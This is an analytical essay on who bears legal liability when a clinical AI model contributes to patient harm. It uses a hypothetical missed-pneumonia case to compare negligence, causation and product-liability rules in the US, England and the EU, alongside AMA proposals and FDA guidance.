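A hypothetical case shows where each kind of claim becomes difficult. A hospital uses a commercial model that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia. Staff had X-rayed the sickest patients in the training data with one make of portable machine, so the model gives higher scores to images that look as if they came from that make. The hospital replaces its portable machines with another make and doesn't recheck the model. A man with a cough is X-rayed on a new machine, and the model gives his image a low score. The image shows a faint patch at the base of one lung, but the radiologist reports the lungs as clear. An emergency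 physician sends him home without antibiotics, and he dies of pneumonia a few days later.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the family must prove that the defendant owed the man a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused his death. A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of a reasonably competent person or organisation in the same position. In ordinary civil cases, the family must show that each of these points is more likely than not to be true.

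The radiologist and the hospital clearly owed the patient a duty of care. Whether the developer also owed him one is less certain, because it never met him and its contract was with the hospital.

The shortcut matters little to whether the radiologist was in breach, because expert witnesses will look at the X-ray. If any competent radiologist would have reported the patch, she fell below the standard even though the model agreed with her, but she probably met the standard if many would have missed it.

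The family could sue the hospital for failing to recheck the model after changing machines. They would need the hospital's purchasing and testing records, and probably an expert on what other hospitals do. If few hospitals recheck their models, the hospital can argue that it followed normal practice. Judges can find a whole profession's normal practice careless, but they seldom do.

### Proving what the model did

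The family also has to show that the hospital's omission caused the death. They must establish that the change of machine made the model miss this pneumonia, that a higher score would have changed the radiologist's report, and that earlier treatment would have saved him.

An expert could test for the shortcut by altering the man's X-ray to look as if it came from the old machine and seeing whether the score jumps. The expert would need the original image, the exact version of the model and permission to run it. But the developer may call the model a trade secret, or may have replaced that version since.

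The hospital's own statistics might be enough without identifying the cue. Suppose the model used to flag 80 of every 100 patients with pneumonia and flags only 50 on the new machines. It now misses 50, of whom it would have missed 20 anyway. The chance that the change explains a particular miss is

(50 − 20) / 50 = 60%,

assuming that the patients are similar and that the new machines didn't help the model with anyone. That is just enough. If the model still flagged 65 patients, the figure would be 15/35, or 43%, and the family would fail on this evidence, although the change had harmed other patients too.

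These statistics can't show whether the model relied on a shortcut or just performs poorly on unfamiliar pixel values. The difference may not matter to the family, since the model failed on the new machine either way.

The radiologist may not know whether a higher score would have changed her mind. Her testimony would be weak evidence in any case, because she has an interest in the answer. A court might look at how often she and her colleagues changed their reports after a high score.

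Whether earlier treatment would have saved him is again a question of probability. If the risk of death is r₀ with prompt treatment and r₁ with delay, and delay never helps, the chance that the delay caused a given death is

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁.

This exceeds 50% only if the delay more than doubles the risk. For the man with pneumonia, invented risks of 5% and 15% give 67%. For an asthmatic from the earlier example who died at home, risks of 5% in intensive care and 30% at home give 83%.

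A late sepsis alert is much harder to sue over. A figure cited by Dutta and colleagues suggests that each hour's delay multiplies the risk of death by 1.04. At that rate, a three-hour delay would raise the risk by about 12%, and the chance that it caused a particular death would be about 11%. That chance would pass 50% only after a delay of roughly 18 hours. A faulty alert could therefore cause many deaths across a hospital system, yet no single family could prove causation from the statistics.

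Courts treat these calculations with caution, because other facts about a patient may make an average misleading. They also differ on whether to award damages for a lost chance of a cure. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim of a man whose doctor's delay had reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Some American states would award part of the damages in such a case.

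### Product liability

Under strict product liability, the family has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. American law divides defects into manufacturing defects, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Every copy of a locked model is the same, so a shortcut would be a design defect, or a warning defect if the developer knew that the model was unreliable on other machines.

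One wrong score doesn't prove a defect, because even a good diagnostic model misses some cases. In many American states, the family would have to propose a reasonable alternative design, such as a model trained on rebalanced data, and show that it would have been safer. Proving this takes much the same experts and documents as a negligence claim. Under British and EU law, the test is instead whether the product was as safe as people are generally entitled to expect. The model's reliance on a shortcut would help the family here, since people don't expect a pneumonia score to depend on the make of the machine. The developer's best reply would be that the new machine wasn't among the tested machines listed in the model's instructions.

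A product liability claim also depends on whether software counts as a product. Product liability traditionally covered physical goods, and courts have sometimes treated software as a service or as information.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, reproduced by Justia, shows how much a case can depend on what a family alleges. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff carried out the tests, and HeartWise's staff entered the measurements into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother said a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an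 undetected congenital heart condition.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for wrongful death, alleging fraud and negligence. The trial judge ruled against her on everything without a trial. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer wasn't liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That was one reason the Supreme Court gave, but it applied only to the negligence claim against HeartWise, and there were several others:

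- The agreement made HeartWise responsible for supplying the software, entering the measurements correctly and returning the report. The widow's complaint was about diagnosis and referral, which were the doctors' job.
- She did not allege that HeartWise had entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols, and she had no evidence of either.
- On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint hadn't alleged this and her experts hadn't testified to it. Her cardiologist blamed the clinic for using a programme meant for people in their fifties on a man of 29.
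- The negligence she described was in medical care. An Alabama statute governs such claims, and she had conceded that it didn't apply to HeartWise.

The court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise because there was enough evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, who had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims. The opinion did not settle who, if anyone, would pay damages.

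The court's statement that HeartWise's responsibilities included accurate protocols is the most useful passage for a family harmed by a shortcut. A scanner shortcut is arguably an inaccuracy of that kind. A family that alleged it from the start, and had an expert who could demonstrate it, would have a much better case than Sampson's widow. The comparison is limited because the software applied set protocols and the opinion doesn't discuss machine learning.

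The widow did not plead product liability either, so the court never decided whether the software was a product. Bradley's *Alabama Chapter of DRI's Product Liability Defenses* (2019) explains that a manufacturer in Alabama must make a product reasonably safe for its intended use but is not liable for all harm from it. Patients there can also bring product claims against hospitals, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital* (2024), they still have to prove that the hospital breached the standard of care.

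### The independent-review test

American regulators exempt some decision-support software because they expect clinicians to check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded this software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions, one of which, quoted by the FDA from the statute, is that it is meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them for a decision about an individual patient.

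Another condition rules out software that analyses medical images, so the pneumonia model is a device however well its output is explained. The independent-review test matters for models that use measurements and records, such as the asthma model or a sepsis score.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A doctor reading such a label for the asthma model would learn that asthma is an input. She might not learn that the model treats asthma as protective, or that it does so because past patients with asthma received intensive care. A developer could therefore follow the recommendations and still leave her unable to find the error.

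The final guidance came out in January 2026. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes it as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. In one respect, though, the guidance gives the agency more reason to refuse the exemption. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alert may well fail on urgency, because a physician with minutes to act can't reconstruct how the software produced its score.

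Software that is exempt from FDA device regulation can still lead to a lawsuit. The developer might use the exemption in its defence, arguing that it designed the product for a doctor to check and that the doctor failed to do so. The patient's family could answer that the developer supplied too little information for a proper check. If the software is regulated as a device, full premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, following the US Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Clearance based on similarity to an existing device, a common route for imaging software, generally does not block those claims.

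### Proposals from doctors, hospitals and device makers

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, issued a series of positions on liability in late 2026. Its non-binding governance framework of 13 October covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Under the framework, accountability depends on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

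At the end of the month the AMA published an issue brief on liability that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). When physicians have little control over a model's development or use, in the AMA's view, nobody should rely on them as the safeguard that keeps it from harming a patient. The AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*), which can oblige a hospital to reimburse the developer for claims over its product. Under such a clause, the family in the pneumonia case could win against the developer and the hospital would still bear the cost.

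On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further and adopted a policy of lobbying for new laws. Bettelheim lists the main demands:

- protection from liability for physicians who used an AI product as intended
- responsibility for hospitals, insurers or vendors that require the use of a product that then causes harm
- a legal duty on AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

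NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA also wants to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or not to follow its advice. In earlier principles, the AMA had asked for limited liability within existing malpractice law, according to Imaging Technology News' *AMA Issues New Principles for AI Development, Deployment and Use*.

The two protections, read broadly, would cover a doctor whether she followed a model or ignored it. A patient whose doctor overlooked an obvious sign of illness could then lose a claim that malpractice law now allows. Much will depend on whether "as intended" in a statute includes using one's own judgement. If it does, the radiologist who missed a clearly visible patch would still be liable.

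Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how models perform, Bettelheim reports, because flaws in a black-box model are hard to find. But a developer can't monitor a model properly unless the hospital shares patient outcomes and notice of changes to its scanners. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative-AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. Lighter monitoring would also affect liability by leaving families with fewer records to use in court.

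Some state legislatures have focused on the clinician's role instead. California enacted a law in 2026 that will require health facilities, from January 2027, to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). This should help a nurse whose hospital tells her to act on every alert, but it could also make it harder for a doctor to argue in court that she had no choice but to follow the AI.

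### How mock jurors judge doctors

In the United States, juries often decide malpractice cases that go to trial. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults short accounts in which a physician accepted or rejected a model's advice and the patient was then harmed. When the model recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice had a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the model recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the risk.

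*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation similar to the missed pneumonia. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
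|---|---|---|
| No model involved | 56% | 65% |
| Model also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| Model found it, radiologist didn't | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist got little or no protection when the model had made the same mistake, since the small differences from the first row were not significant, and her position was clearly worse when the model had been right. In some comparisons, participants were more lenient when told how often the model was wrong, so a hospital's error statistics could matter to the radiologist's defence as well as to the family's claim.

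These participants read summaries and voted alone, whereas a real jury hears opposing experts, receives instructions from a judge and discusses the case. The results still give radiologists a reason to fear overriding a flag. A cautious radiologist might order a scan for every flagged patient, including the many flagged in error, because a jury will see only the case in which the flag was right.

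### United Kingdom

Under the *Bolam* test, established in English law in 1957, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that opinion must also stand up to logical analysis. A doctor therefore can't defend a decision solely by showing that a model's output supported it, but reliance on a well-tested model could become accepted practice over time.

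The NHS trust that employs the radiologist is liable for her negligence, and NHS Resolution, a public body, pays the damages from a fund that trusts pay into. She wouldn't normally pay anything herself, but she could still face a complaint, an investigation by her regulator and a good deal of distress.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Goods include components, so software built into an X-ray machine probably counts. It is much more doubtful whether a model that the hospital uses over the internet counts. English courts have been reluctant to treat software supplied without a physical medium as goods, although they have mostly considered the question under other laws. A producer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific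 knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak for a scanner shortcut, which has been a well-known problem since 2018.

The Law Commission has taken on a review of product liability that includes digital products. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on AI harms for consultation in January 2026. Under the draft, an AI system is not a legal person and can't be liable itself, so a claimant has to identify a person or company to hold liable. The taskforce considers existing negligence principles flexible enough to cover AI. Such a statement carries weight with lawyers but doesn't bind a court, and the family would still lack evidence about the model.

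*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (2025), a white paper, calls for product liability to be reformed before AI tools give clinicians recommendations. Until then, the paper favours tools that supply information and leave the conclusion to the clinician. It was supported by the charitable foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and complaints and so has an interest in how liability is allocated.

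### European Union

The EU has done the most to solve the family's problem of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product, including software a hospital uses over the internet. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The older rules still apply to a model sold before then, unless someone later modifies it substantially.

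A family that presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to comply, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

A further presumption applies when, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The family then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The directive's recitals mention machine learning and innovative medical devices as sources of such complexity, as well as cases in which a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The hospital's drop from 80 to 50 detected cases might initially be enough to meet that standard. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example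 by showing that the model gives the man's X-ray the same low score when the image is converted to the style of the old machine.

The manufacturer can't reduce the compensation it owes the family because the radiologist also missed the patch. It may later recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. It can also argue that the defect was undiscoverable, unless the member state has removed that defence.

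National negligence law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault and causation easier to prove in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 for lack of agreement. Some countries already make proof easier for patients. German law, for example, presumes an error if the harm came from a risk that the hospital could fully control, and a family might argue that a change of scanner is such a risk.

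The AI Act, a separate EU law, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output. Hospitals must assign this task to staff with the necessary training and authority. Oversight is only a partial remedy for a scanner shortcut, since clinicians often miss biased outputs even when shown a heatmap. The duty may help more in court, because a manufacturer that ignored a mandatory requirement could have its product presumed defective.

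That help will come late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that legislators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a family would have to rely mainly on existing medical device rules.

### Who would probably pay for the missed pneumonia

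The answers below assume that competent radiologists would have reported the patch. For the EU, they also assume that the hospital bought the model after 9 December 2026.

| | Most promising claim | Main obstacle | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Malpractice, against the radiologist and the hospital | Proving that earlier treatment would have saved him | Their malpractice insurers |
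| England | Negligence, against the NHS trust | The same | NHS Resolution, for the trust |
| European Union | Product liability, against the manufacturer, along with negligence against the hospital | Showing that a defect was likely | The manufacturer or its insurer, possibly sharing the cost with the hospital |

In the United States and England, a lawyer would have little reason to investigate the model. The radiologist's mistake is visible on the X-ray, and another radiologist can testify about it. A claim over the shortcut would need expensive experts and the developer's cooperation. The case would probably settle without anyone learning why the model gave a low score, and the model would keep missing pneumonia in other patients.

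If the patch was so faint that most radiologists would have missed it, the claim against her fails in all three legal systems. An American or English family would need to prove that the hospital should have rechecked the model, or that the developer sold a defective one, and might well recover no compensation. An EU family would still have a reasonable claim against the manufacturer. If the instructions had excluded the new machine, liability would probably move to the hospital in all three systems.

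### Whether liability should move away from clinicians

One argument for moving liability to developers is that they can prevent some errors far more cheaply than anyone else. American judges sometimes assess negligence with the Hand formula, under which a precaution is due if its cost B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L. Suppose a hidden shortcut in a model causes an expected loss, PL, of $20,000 a year at each of 200 hospitals, and finding it would cost $1 million. No hospital would spend that much to avoid its own $20,000 loss, but a developer that had to pay for the combined $4 million loss would.

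The same reasoning can support holding the hospital liable. Checking the model after the hospital changes scanners might cost $15,000 and prevent an expected loss of $100,000. The developer may not know that the hospital has bought new machines. A law that made developers pay for every loss would give the hospital less reason to check.

Clinicians can prevent a different kind of error, because they can see the patient. If they were never liable for following a model, some might look less carefully at the X-ray, although professional pride and the fear of harming someone would still give them good reason to take care. A rule that protects a radiologist only if she has competently read the X-ray herself would avoid this risk without making her liable for errors caused by the scanner.

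Patients' interests don't always match those of doctors. A malpractice claim is slow and uncertain, but the defendant is familiar and usually insured. A small software company may have neither the money nor the insurance to pay damages for a death, so the AMA's demand for compulsory insurance matters. If a legislature protected doctors before making it easier to sue developers, some families would have nobody to claim from.

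Developers object that strict liability would raise prices and keep useful models off the market. These effects could be real, particularly for small companies, and patients would suffer if a good model never reached them. But when a claim over a model's error fails for lack of proof, the patient or family already bears the loss.

A compromise would let the family claim against the hospital, which would then recover the developer's share of the damages. The hospital has the records and the contract, and is more likely than the family to obtain the developer's test results. It would also have a reason to demand those results before buying the model. The arrangement fails if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, because it then pays for the developer's mistakes as well as its own.
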